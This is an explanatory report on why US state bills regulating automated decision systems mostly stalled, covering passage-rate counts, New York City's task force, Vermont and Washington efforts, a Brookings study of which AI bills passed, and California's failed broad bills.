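# Why state algorithmic accountability bills stalled and what that predicts for AI safety laws

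## What are algorithmic accountability bills, and how many became law?

An algorithmic accountability bill is a proposed law that would require those who build or use an automated decision system to disclose, test, explain or take responsibility for it. An automated decision system (ADS) is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that someone uses to make one. Legislators in US states have introduced such bills since about 2018, mostly without success. Colorado passed a broad one in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. California, New York and Illinois enacted narrower laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models. How well the older bills' record predicts the future of these newer laws depends partly on what those bills would have required and how many of them really failed.

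Much of the early pressure for such bills came from errors in government software. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan's automated system for unemployment insurance claims flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state later reviewed some of those cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In April 2015, more than 26,000 unemployment appeals were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The Markup's *Why It's So Hard to Regulate Algorithms* reports that some of the people the state wrongly accused lost their homes and filed for bankruptcy. It also describes software that cut home-care benefits for thousands of people in several states, and policing software that sent officers disproportionately to Black and Hispanic neighborhoods.

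### What the bills would require

The mildest duty in these bills is to keep an inventory of the systems an agency uses. A notice duty requires the agency or company to tell people when software played a part in a decision about them. In an impact assessment, a system's builder or user reviews its purpose, data, risks and possible bias in writing, before or during its use. A bias audit tests whether the system treats groups differently, for example by race or sex, and some bills would require an outsider to do the testing. A right of appeal lets a person contest the decision. Some bills would ban discriminatory systems. A bill can also create a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue instead of leaving enforcement to officials.

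The Michigan case shows how these duties differ. A system that wrongly accuses nearly everyone it flags, whatever their race or sex, could pass a bias audit. An impact assessment that covered accuracy would have been more likely to catch the problem. Notice and appeal would have helped people only after they were accused.

*Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a guide for state policymakers from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, gives examples of these bills from 2021. Vermont's H 236 would have required an inventory of government systems, California's AB 13 would have required impact assessments when agencies buy them, and New York's A 6042 would have required external audits. Washington's SB 5116 would have required any agency that wanted to use an automated decision system to publish a report giving the system's name, purpose and data, and saying whether anyone had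 independently tested it for bias. It would also have banned discriminatory systems and given people notice and a right of appeal. California's bill was much weaker on reporting. According to The Markup, it encouraged vendors to submit an impact report with their bids but did not require them to.

Washington's and California's bills would have regulated government use, binding state agencies, and private companies only to the extent that they sold software to the state. A second group of bills covers decisions made by companies, usually "consequential decisions", which affect access to something important, such as a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care or schooling. The broader bills in this group divide duties between the developer, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. Others cover a single industry or purpose, such as Colorado's SB 169 on insurance or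 Illinois's HB 53 on hiring.

Both groups depend on a definition of the ADS, which is hard to draft. New Jersey's S 1943, a consumer finance bill, defined it as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision-making". The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that such wording would probably cover the traffic counts behind automatic lane closures on a highway. California's AB 13 covered only "high-risk" applications that materially affect a person.

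Frontier AI bills apply to developers of the most capable general AI models and aim to prevent catastrophic harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey of 2025 legislation, observes that lawmakers deliberately set these bills apart from bills on discrimination and individual harm. The California and New York versions cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They therefore exclude a lender's credit-scoring software, which takes far less computing to train, but can cover a model that is never used to decide loans.

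### How a bill passes or dies

Bills follow much the same path in every state. One or more legislators introduce a bill in their chamber, which assigns it to one or more committees by subject. At this stage, only committee members can debate and amend it. If they approve it and it would cost the state money, it often has to pass a fiscal committee too. The full chamber then holds a floor vote. The second chamber repeats the process, and if both pass the same text, the governor signs or vetoes it.

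Most state bills never reach a floor vote. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) uses about a million bills collected from state legislatures' websites, covering about ten sessions per state. In the average state, 41% of bills received floor action, and most of the rest stalled in committee. The share that reached the floor was below 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts, compared with 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

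Governors veto few of the bills that legislatures pass. In Washington State's 2025 session, legislators introduced 1,905 bills and passed 423, of which the governor fully vetoed one, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Statistical Summary 2025* (2025). The other 1,482 did not get through the legislature that year. The Markup found that most bills on government algorithms also failed in the legislature, either immediately upon introduction or in committee after brief hearings. Governors did veto a few AI bills, which are well known partly because they got so far. These include California's frontier bill SB 1047 in 2024 and Virginia's HB 2094, a broad bill on company decisions, in 2025.

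A stalled bill can still become law later, because many legislatures sit in two-year sessions and let bills carry over from the first year to the second. California was in the second year of such a session in 2026, and several bills resumed where they had stopped (Alajaji, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, 2026). Carry-over can greatly change a count of enacted bills. Ohio enacted six bills in 2025 counting only those introduced that year, and 38 including those carried over (Quorum, *2025 State Legislative Trends Report*, 2025).

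Companion bills also make the success rate of proposals look lower than it is. Sponsors often introduce the same proposal in the house and the senate at once, to save time or to show support in both chambers, and usually only one of the two bills becomes law. If 50 proposals were each introduced in both chambers, and one bill from each pair became law, every proposal would have succeeded, but the success rate counted by bills would be 50%.

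### How many AI bills became law

Nobody keeps an official national tally of accountability bills, so the usual figures cover AI bills of every kind. Three of the main counts use lists kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of state lawmakers. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues) uses the NCSL list for 2018 to August 2022. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States* (Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn) adds up the NCSL's yearly summaries for 2019 to 2024. The analysis in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* uses the NCSL database but excludes bills unrelated to AI. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) instead uses a Vanderbilt University database of bills active in 2025.

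Two samples are much narrower. Gluck and colleagues kept only 2025 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose figures Winters and Weiland also give, tracks only bills that apply to private organizations across sectors. The last row of the table covers all 2025 state bills, whatever their subject, and comes from the *2025 State Sessions Recap* (2025) by FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative data.

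| Source | What it counts | Bills | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | AI bills, 2018 to August 2022 | 181 | 27 | 14.9% |
| Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn | AI bills, 2019 to 2024 | 888 | 142 | 16.0% |
| UC Davis | AI bills, 2020 to 2025 | 1,116 | 175 | 15.7% |
| Winters and Weiland (Vanderbilt) | AI bills active in 2025 | 1,065 | 219 | 20.6% |
| Gluck and colleagues | Bills affecting private-sector AI, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
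| Winters and Weiland (IAPP) | General private-sector AI bills, to July 2025 | 56 | 6 | 10.7% |
| FiscalNote | All state bills, 2025 | about 135,500 | nearly 29,000 | about 21% |

In the broad counts, between 15% and 21% of AI bills became law, compared with about 10% in the narrow ones. The first reason for the gap is that the counts define an AI bill differently. The broad lists include bills that fund university research, set up a task force or update a criminal statute to cover deepfakes, and these meet less resistance than bills that impose a new duty on business. Even a list from a single source needs cleaning, because UC Davis researchers found that nearly 400 of about 1,500 bills in the NCSL database were not about AI.

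Sources also differ on what counts as a law. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's 142 approvals include 15 measures that legislatures adopted but did not enact. Excluding them lowers the approval rate to 14.3%. Counts for 2025 differ more. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 new AI laws in 38 states, less than half the Vanderbilt figure. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) reports 22 laws out of 260 measures by late June.

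The date of a count matters because a count made mid-session includes pending bills in its denominator, as if they had failed. The UC Davis researchers found that AI bills that succeed take a median of ten months, and that many bills in New York, New Jersey and California were still pending. Gluck and colleagues' method raised the rate instead. They counted a bill as enacted once it had passed both chambers, and nine of their 20 still needed a governor's decision when they published. Their rate would be 5.2% if they had counted only the eleven signed laws.

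Duplicate bills lower the share that became law. Some are companion bills, and others are bills that sponsors reintroduce session after session. Washington's ADS bill failed in 2020, its successor stalled in committee, and the sponsor expected to introduce an updated version. A count over several years treats these as separate failures, though they are closer to one proposal that had not yet passed. Copying between states also makes it harder to count distinct proposals. The ACLU (2026), working with Brown University on 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, describes proposals that often reuse and refine one another's language.

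The national passage rate for AI bills also depends partly on which states introduce them. New York legislators introduced 128 of the 888 bills in Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's data and passed three. Excluding New York raises the national rate from 16% to 18%. New York passes a small share of its bills on any subject. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026) puts the share at 8.9%, compared with about 70% in Colorado and 1.1% in Minnesota.

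### Why "most failed" proves little

Most state bills fail, whatever their topic. The 21% pass rate for all bills in 2025 is close to the 20% per two-year session in LexisNexis' *Why State Legislative Passage Rates Vary* (2020). AI bills passed at about the same rate or a slightly lower one, depending on the count. Van Erven's comparison by topic also shows low pass rates in the 15 states that enacted the most laws, from 20% for trade bills to 36% for agriculture, with most topics in the 20s.

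The general rate is uncertain. Dividing all laws by all bills gives the 21%, but FiscalNote's state average for 2025 is 28%, because averaging the states' rates gives Colorado's roughly 730 bills as much weight as New York's 18,800. Winters and Weiland put the number of bills in the preceding legislative year at nearly 250,000, far above FiscalNote's totals. According to Ballotpedia (2025), states enacted at most 22,880 bills in any year from 2011 to 2024, so a total of 250,000 would mean a general rate of only about 9%. The larger total probably includes resolutions or bills carried over from the year before. About 20% seems the most reasonable single estimate, though it is not precise.

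It is also too high a benchmark for contested bills, because much of what legislatures pass is routine. Alex Valdez, a Colorado state representative, told FiscalNote that around 60% of the bills there are clean-up measures and revisions that few people oppose. Valdez said that perhaps 100 bills a year involve major policy debates, and that those are more likely to fail. An accountability bill that puts new duties on companies or agencies belongs in that second group. None of the general counts separates contested bills from routine ones, so there is no good figure for how often contested bills pass.

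### Accountability bills on their own

The Markup published the best early count of state bills on government use of automated decision systems (ADS). Its reporters found nearly 40 bills to study or regulate such use in the four years after New York City created a task force on the subject in 2018. One had passed, a Vermont bill that set up a study group. Several others were still pending, but their sponsors and supporters thought they had little chance of passing. At the general passage rate of 20%, about eight of the 40 would have become law.

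That account is out of date. By the end of 2024, states had approved 52 of the 296 bills on government use in Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's data, or 18%. They include California and Connecticut measures requiring inventories or risk assessments of government systems, so at least some of the duties that failed early on passed later.

Of the 210 bills from 2025 in Gluck and colleagues' sample, about 11% covered companies' use of high-risk AI or automated decisions. Nineteen of these failed to move past introduction and five advanced beyond one chamber, but no state enacted a new standalone law of this type that year. At the usual rate of enactment, two dozen bills would have produced about five laws.

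Those comparisons mix different years, states and counting rules. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's figures by topic allow a safer comparison within one dataset. States approved 36 of 169 bills that set up studies or commissions (21%) and, as above, 18% of those on government use. They approved 16 of 138 bills on "responsible use" (12%), a category that covers bills against algorithmic discrimination, and 23 of 264 on private-sector use (9%). The categories overlap, and the private-sector one includes grants to businesses as well as duties on them, so the differences are rough. Still, the same people applied the same rules to the same states and years, and bills on private-sector use passed at less than half the rate of bills to study AI. That gap is better evidence of a special difficulty than the fact that most accountability bills failed.

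A count of standalone bills also misses duties written into other laws. Connecticut's SB 1295, which became law in 2025, amended the state's data privacy act to cover automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on consumers. That same year, the state's SB 2, which began as a broad bill on high-risk AI, passed the senate in much reduced form and then died.

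## Did legislatures lack the information and staff to act?

The first accountability bills mostly dealt with government use of automated decision systems, and they may have stalled partly because sponsors often could not find out which systems their own states' agencies used. Governors and agencies caused much of this lack of information. Another possible reason is that many state legislatures meet for only part of the year and have few staff to work on a technical subject. There is less evidence that short staffing was to blame, since some of the best-staffed legislatures also had a poor record.

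### New York City's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. He had been unable to answer constituents' questions about the results of such systems. City officials objected that the bill was impractical, might create security risks and could let people game the systems once they understood them. A later draft would have had the mayor publish a list of every automated decision system in use and its purpose. The version the council passed in December, by 47 votes to 0, only set up a task force to recommend rules and included no disclosure duty. Richardson's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019) gives the fullest account of these events and was written by researchers and advocates who had pressed the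 city for more openness throughout.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force had 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers, and 18 months to report. It got stuck on defining an automated decision system. The law covered any computerized algorithm used to "make or assist in making decisions" at an agency. Read literally, this includes adding up a column in a spreadsheet, as the task force pointed out in its final report (2019). Some members wanted to keep the broad wording so that no important system was left out. Others thought it would force agencies to review too much trivial software. After months of debate, they gave up on a definition and instead proposed criteria for ranking the systems, such as whether a system uses personal information and how badly it could affect someone's liberty or finances.

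Members also had few examples of the city's systems to study. In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor appointed the task force, its chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, told the council that the city did not plan to list its systems for the task force or the public. According to Richardson, the chairs admitted that the group had not reviewed any. By the time it finished, it had reviewed four, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Some members had argued that they needed examples to make sensible recommendations. Others replied that the city could not easily pick out examples under such a broad definition, and that legal and security limits might prevent it from sharing them. Without examples, the task force had more trouble settling the definition, which left the city with a reason not to provide any.

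The final recommendations included a central office to guide agencies and a process for reporting high-priority systems. Members sometimes chose general recommendations over more specific ones to reach consensus. One member later called the whole effort a "waste", according to The Markup. A week after the mayor released the report, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring annual reports on every system. The technology committee heard the bill in January 2020 and then postponed it until the next session, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. State and Local Government Task Forces Continue to Examine Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

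The city then surveyed its agencies under an executive order from the mayor. *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting* (Thamkittikasem, 2020) lists 16 tools in nine agencies, while the other 35 agencies reported none. Task force members told The Markup that they suspected a severe undercount. Some of the shortfall came from the survey's rules, which counted a tool only if it relied on complex data analysis, supported agency decisions and had a material effect on the public. Of those tools, agencies had to report only the ones that used AI or personally identifying information, but this second filter seems to have removed nothing, because every agency reported as many tools as it had identified. If agencies missed many systems, they probably did so when deciding which ones met the basic definition. The transportation department, for example, reported none, although the task force had reviewed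 one of its systems a year earlier.

The list was short, but it answered some of the questions that had prompted Vacca's bill. The child welfare agency used a model to choose about 3,000 of its 56,000 yearly investigations for extra review. The jails scored people's propensity for violence to help decide where to house them. The education department used formulas to rate teachers, and the ratings affected tenure and pay. Officials needed about four months to explain the survey to agencies and compile the results, which suggests that the city could have given the task force a similar list in 2018. New York City now compiles a list every year under Local Law 35, and the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation (2025) published the fifth edition.

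### Vermont's study and its inventory

Vermont set up the first state study group, also in 2018. The group reported in 2020 that it had not identified many uses of AI in state and local government. Brian Cina, a state representative, told The Markup that this proved little, because nobody had asked every agency what it used. Cina also complained in early 2022 that the state had ignored the group's recommendations, which included a permanent AI commission.

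The complaint was soon outdated. In May 2022 the legislature passed Act 132, which created a Division of Artificial Intelligence and an advisory council and required an inventory of all automated decision systems in state government, according to the Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *Act No. 132 (H.410)* (2022). The study group's work therefore led, after two years, to roughly the kind of law it had proposed.

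The first inventory contained 11 systems. Nailor (2022), in *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage*, described six that secured or monitored the state's computers, three that analyzed images of road signs, pavement or land cover, and two that processed documents. No independent tester had checked any of them for bias, but few of them could have treated people unfairly in the way that legislators feared. Nailor, who ran the state's technology agency, also asked the legislature to narrow the inventory to AI, because the legal definition of an ADS took in many apps, algorithms and spreadsheets that posed minimal risk. By January 2024 the list had grown to 16 tools, according to the Vermont Technology Alliance's *What Does Vermont's Public AI Inventory Reveal?*

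The list may mean that Vermont made few automated decisions about people. It may also have missed some, because the agency was looking mainly for AI, and some of the software that did the most harm elsewhere may have been much simpler. For example, a fixed formula can set a disabled person's hours of home care without any machine learning. Narrowing the definition as Nailor proposed would make the inventory easier to keep but more likely to miss such a system.

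### Washington's repeated attempts

Washington State's legislators tried for longer than any others to pass a bill. A 2019 bill on government systems died in committee, and Senator Bob Hasegawa's SB 5116 stalled in 2021 and again in 2022. Hasegawa's effort did lead legislators to create a study group in the 2021 budget. They asked it to recommend changes in law and policy and test them on a system an agency was already using, by December 1, according to WaTech (2021), the state's information technology agency. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report* confirms that the group met the deadline.

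However, the group rejected the ACLU of Washington's proposal to survey the agencies, according to minutes that The Markup read. Jon Pincus, a volunteer member who supported the bill, gives a more favorable account in The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state*. He found the agency officials candid and willing to make progress. The members agreed that the state should assess new systems when buying them, evaluate existing ones that have legal effects on people, and disclose and monitor both. They examined a Department of Corrections system that affected tens of thousands of people and concluded that it had been inadequately monitored and tested for bias. They also wrote that state agencies already used "a large number and range" of automated decision systems.

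This agreement did not extend to the text of a bill. Hasegawa scaled back SB 5116 in 2022, but the state's chief privacy officer, who had facilitated the study group, testified against it. So did the office of Governor Jay Inslee, which warned that the bill could endanger systems the government depended on. Expecting a veto, legislators instead voted to fund an inventory, due by the end of the year. Inslee vetoed the funding and told agencies to carry out a slower inventory without it. In February 2023 Hasegawa called the results so far "dismal", and most agencies had apparently not replied.

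Hasegawa's next bill, SB 5356, would have required accountability reports, an inventory, audits and a review board, and would have banned discrimination by automated systems. At its hearing, 790 people and organizations registered support and 19 registered opposition, including the governor's office, WaTech and two technology trade groups. Such sign-ins show how well each side organized rather than what the public thought. The estimated cost for the first two years had risen to $23 million, from a partial estimate of $8.5 million for the 2021 bill. Hasegawa had drafted a substitute that moved almost everything into a statement of intent with no legal force, but the governor's office did not respond and Hasegawa never offered it. The committee let its deadline pass without a vote.

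Governor Inslee instructed WaTech to write guidance for Washington agencies on developing and buying automated decision systems (WaTech 2023). Like New York City's mayor, he preferred measures that the executive branch could control.

### How missing information held up bills

Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington told The Markup that lawmakers "kept asking" which systems the state used, which agencies had not told them. Legislators hesitated to regulate something that might turn out to be rare, so the bill stalled, although it would have required agencies to disclose their systems. Lawmakers asked the same question when the next session began. Legislators and advocates who worked on bills in California, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan and New York also said they did not clearly know what their agencies used. Researchers who requested the information directly often received incomplete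 answers or none.

A study group is an obvious way for a legislature to get information it lacks, but legislatures often rejected those too. Bills to create one failed in Massachusetts, New York State, California, Hawaii and Virginia. In 2019, Hawaii's senate passed a nonbinding resolution asking the state to convene a task force, but no task force met, and a binding version failed the next year.

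Washington's experience is hard to explain by a lack of information alone. By 2022 its legislators had a consensus report and a worked example of an inadequately tested system. They lacked a full count and tried to fund one, but the governor, who opposed the bill, vetoed the money. The lack of information therefore partly resulted from political opposition. It may also have had more innocent causes, since agencies had received an unfunded request about a category that experts had struggled to define. Industry groups exploited the same uncertainty in their campaigns against bills such as California's AB 13.

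If missing information had been the main obstacle, stronger duties should have followed once governments began to publish inventories of their AI systems. It is early to judge, but so far inventories have spread more easily than rights for the people affected. Vermont and Connecticut publish lists of the AI their agencies use, and California has also legislated on inventories or risk assessments of government systems. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examined what such measures let an affected person do, using interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and 49 governance documents from 19 states. In North Carolina, duties that make the state's AI systems visible to officials were in effect. Agencies also had to notify people, but nobody could enforce that duty, and procedures for challenging or correcting a decision were only advisory.

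Federal policy shows a similar pattern. Since December 2020, federal agencies have had to inventory their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum added notice, opt-outs, human review and appeals. Its 2025 replacement dropped the notice and opt-outs but kept the inventories. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest that an inventory may build public trust before anyone can use it to contest a decision, though they present this as a risk to test, and their detailed evidence comes from one state. Inventories unsurprisingly meet less resistance than rights of appeal, since an inventory mainly takes staff time, while an appeal can force an agency to reverse a decision.

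### Measuring a legislature's capacity

Even a well-informed legislator needs time and help to write a technical bill. Political scientists usually measure this capacity by legislative professionalism, which is how closely a state legislature resembles Congress in pay, days in session and staff per member. The standard measure, Peverill Squire's index, divides each of these by the figure for Congress and averages the three ratios, so a legislature that matched Congress on all three would score 1.

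Suppose, with invented round numbers, that Congress pays its members $180,000, sits for 150 days a year and has 20 staff per member. A state that pays $45,000, sits for 60 days and has two staff per member would have ratios to Congress of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10, and its score would be their average, 0.25. A second state could get the same score with ratios of 0.55 for pay, 0.15 for days and 0.05 for staff. Its members would earn more than twice as much but have half as many staff, and staff probably matter more than pay for a bill on automated decisions. The index also doesn't measure whether any of the staff understand software.

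*The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) ranked 43 states by the professionalism index and counted their AI bills in the 2023–2024 sessions. California, Pennsylvania, New York and Massachusetts had the most professional legislatures, and South Dakota, Utah, North Dakota and New Hampshire had the least professional. Professional legislatures under Democratic control tended to have more AI bills, whereas North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one each. But Virginia ranked 33rd for professionalism and fifth for the number of AI bills, and Texas ranked 24th and seventh. More importantly, the count mostly reflects how many bills legislators introduce, and staff can help a member draft a bill that later stalls.

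### The Brookings study of which bills passed

The most detailed attempt to link passage to the character of a state comes from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, took 386 AI bills that Brookings was tracking in October 2025, with at least one from every state. They sorted them into three themes:

- **Responsible governance**, such as rules and institutions for government's own use of AI. Legislatures had passed 44 of 114 bills (38.6%), and 64 were still active.
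- **Transparency and trust**, the largest group. Legislatures had passed 15.5%, and 80% were still active.
- **Protection of the individual**, which includes fairness in areas such as health care decisions. This group had the lowest share of bills passed and the highest share still active.

The ranking is consistent with the evidence from 2019 to 2024, when bills on studies and government use did better than bills that put duties on business. The researchers suspect that governance bills pass because they build institutions and provoke little ideological resistance. They also suspect that protection bills make legislators choose between groups such as health insurers and their customers. These guesses are reasonable, but the researchers did not test them.

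The study compared states on six conditions. Four are economic or social: income per person, success in reducing poverty, human capital (education, technical jobs and similar measures), and the business environment. The other two are the governor's party and the party the state's voters lean toward. The study then used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method for finding combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome.

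In QCA, researchers first score how far each state belongs to a set, such as "high-income states" or "states where few bills pass". They then compare the states in each set and remove conditions that seem to make no difference, until a few short combinations remain. Suppose that few bills passed in 20 states, and that eight of those were rich and Democratic-leaning. In the simplest version of QCA, that combination would have a coverage of 0.4, because it accounts for 40% of the cases. Other combinations could account for the rest, so QCA allows several routes to the same result. It also analyzes success and failure separately, because the reasons bills pass may not be the reverse of the reasons they fail. Unlike a regression, it does not estimate how much a richer or better educated population changes a bill's chances.

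Denford and colleagues ran the analysis for three outcomes: bills that had not passed, bills that had not failed, and bills that were still active. They found nine combinations. The right-hand column of the table gives their explanations, which are speculative.

| Outcome | Combination of conditions | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not passed | Weak business environment | Little outside pressure or expertise to move bills |
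| Not passed | Low human capital | Few local experts for legislators to consult |
| Not passed | High income, Democratic-leaning voters | Powerful technology companies resist |
| Not passed | Democratic governor, Republican-leaning voters | Republican legislators deny the governor a victory |
| Not failed | Democratic governor | The governor shields bills from defeat |
| Not failed | Low human capital | Committees leave bills in limbo |
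| Not failed | Strong poverty reduction, Republican-leaning voters | Legislators shelve bills quietly to avoid bad publicity |
| Still active | Strong business environment, Democratic governor and voters | Protecting the public conflicts with business interests |
| Still active | Weak poverty reduction, high human capital, Democratic-leaning voters | Worry about misuse conflicts with support for lucrative industries |

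Low human capital appears under both "not passed" and "not failed", meaning that bills tended to stall in states with fewer graduates and technical workers. This gives some support to the capacity explanation, if the skills of a state's workforce indicate something about the expertise available to its legislators.

But the study's best-known finding is that richer states had more failed AI bills and higher failure rates, as did states with more educated populations. States with stronger business environments and more success against poverty had fewer failures. Denford and colleagues suggest that rich states produce so many bills that their legislatures become congested, and that states with more educated populations attempt more complex bills, which attract more scrutiny and divide their supporters. But they did not measure congestion, complexity or scrutiny. More bills would by themselves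 produce more failures, but not a higher failure rate.

The finding also rests on few cases. Only six governance bills had failed, and the percentages for transparency bills imply that under 5% had failed. If each bill belongs to one theme, fewer than 40 of the 386 had failed. Six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations, more than there are states, so a few bills or a different cut-off for "high income" could change the results. Carry-over rules may also matter, because they determine whether a bill its committee ignored counts as active or dead.

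None of the six conditions describes the legislature. A rich state can still pay its legislators poorly or give them little staff, so the study is at best an indirect test of legislative capacity.

### Professional legislatures that also failed

The record of the most professional legislatures is a more direct test. BSA (2022), a trade association for software companies, counted 125 state bills on AI and automated decision systems in the 2022 sessions, six of which had become law. More than a third were in New York, New Jersey or Massachusetts, which have some of the most professional legislatures, and none of those bills had passed. New Hampshire, which has one of the least professional, enacted an AI law, as did Vermont and Colorado.

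This count gives no sign that professionalism helps a bill, but it is too weak as evidence to show that professionalism hurts. At the national success rate of 5%, about 42 bills would produce only two laws, and if each bill's chances were independent, there would be roughly a one in eight chance of getting none. The laws that did pass also mostly created commissions and task forces rather than new duties.

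New York's longer record is harder to dismiss. The state passed 2.3% of its AI bills from 2019 to 2024, only about a quarter of its already low rate for bills on all subjects. Parinandi and colleagues likewise found no clear effect of legislative professionalism when they compared which states adopted AI laws.

Capacity seems to matter more at the start of the process. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, used the same method to study which states introduce AI bills. They found high activity in younger states with Democratic-leaning voters and in richer states with Democratic governors. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington fit both descriptions. Activity was low in Republican-leaning states and in older, poorer ones. The researchers conclude that some states lack the means to act and others lack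 the will. A shortage of money and staff could therefore help explain why West Virginia introduced few bills, but not why so many failed in New York and New Jersey.

Pass rates might still understate what staff contribute, because a legislature with experts can attempt harder bills, which fail more often. California and New York, whose legislatures are among the most professional, were two of the three states that eventually passed frontier AI laws. A fair test would compare similar bills in legislatures of different capacity, but nobody seems to have done this for accountability bills.

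### What state AI committees added

Since the first task forces, many states have set up AI committees to make up for limited expertise. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched every state for such committees created by the legislature or the governor and found them in 31. Eighteen had published at least one report. Most dated from 2023 or 2024, too late to help with the first wave of bills.

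The researchers scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, giving zero for no mention, one for a brief mention and two for a substantial discussion. Across the 18 reports, the benefits of AI in government services scored 30 out of a possible 36 and the risks scored 21. In health care, the scores were 23 and 17. Benefits also scored higher than risks across all nine areas combined, and no report mentioned any risk in agriculture. This emphasis partly reflects the committees' purposes. Of the 18, 11 aimed to promote economic growth and ten to improve government operations, though 15 also cited responsible governance.

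Migineishvili and colleagues cite evidence from Parinandi and colleagues that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. Committees may contribute by informing legislators and recommending measures, but it is just as plausible that states already inclined to regulate set up committees. Individual cases do not settle which explanation is right. Connecticut's working group reported in 2024, but the state's broad bill on high-risk AI still died in 2025. Colorado passed its broad law in 2024, before its task force reported in 2025.

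The committees' reports covered the main concern of accountability bills, with 61% mentioning discrimination or toxic content, close to the 70% of research papers that did. Only 13% of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the papers, and none discussed AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Legislators who wanted to write frontier AI bills had to look elsewhere for evidence on catastrophic harm.

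## Why did broad bills on company decisions fail in most states?

Bills on government software mostly died in committee. The main bills on consequential decisions by companies often got further, and several failed only in a floor vote in the second chamber or by the governor's veto. Almost any employer, landlord, hospital or insurer may use an automated decision system, so these bills drew opponents from many industries besides technology. Sponsors cut requirements from the bills to win them over, mostly without success. The table shows how the main bills ended, except Colorado's 2024 law, which the state later replaced.

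| Bill | Decisions covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 331 (2023) | Many areas | Died in an Assembly committee |
| District of Columbia, Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act (2023) | Many areas | Never passed |
| California AB 2930 (2024) | Many areas | Never got a final Senate vote |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Many areas | Passed, then vetoed |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Many areas | Died after the senate passed a reduced version |
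| Texas HB 1709 (2025) | Many areas | Gave way to a reduced bill, HB 149, which became law |
| California SB 7 (2025) | Employment | Passed, then vetoed |
| California AB 1018 (2025–2026) | Many areas | Passed the Assembly, never got a Senate floor vote |
| California SB 947 (2026) | Mainly firing and discipline | Became law |

### California's first two attempts

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic California Assembly member, introduced AB 331 in 2023. She based much of it on the Biden administration's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The bill would have banned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified differences in how automated tools treat people, and let victims sue. Developers and deployers would have had to do impact assessments or face substantial fines. Deployers would also have had to tell people when they used a tool to make a consequential decision and, where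 feasible, offer another selection process. Two committees approved the bill, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee then held it on its suspense file, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331*. The suspense file is a list of costly bills that the committee can kill without debating each one.

Business and technology groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had signed a letter opposing the bill. They objected to individuals' right to sue, the fines, the broad scope and the short time companies would have to fix a biased tool. Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that signed the letter, told Capitol Weekly that the group liked the bill's purpose and could accept enforcement by the attorney general, who would not be suing for profit. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that lawmakers often remove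 the right to sue from bills because of industry opposition, and that a bill means little without strong enforcement.

CalChamber also opposed Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill, which left enforcement to public officials, so private lawsuits were only one of several objections. A bill that allows private lawsuits can still pass in California. In 2026 the state enacted SB 1119, which lets children sue if a companion chatbot's operator breaks the law and harms them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But that law applies to one kind of product, whereas AB 331 would have exposed businesses in nearly every industry to lawsuits.

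Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2024 with AB 2930. According to *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), the bill covered essential utilities, criminal justice, adoption, reproductive services and voting, as well as usual areas such as jobs, housing and credit. It passed the Assembly, but the session ended without a final Senate vote.

### How much the software must matter

By 2024, state legislators had largely agreed on a definition of AI, which they took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Rice and colleagues, who worked with many of the legislators, found that the hardest question was how large a part the software must play in a decision before the law applies.

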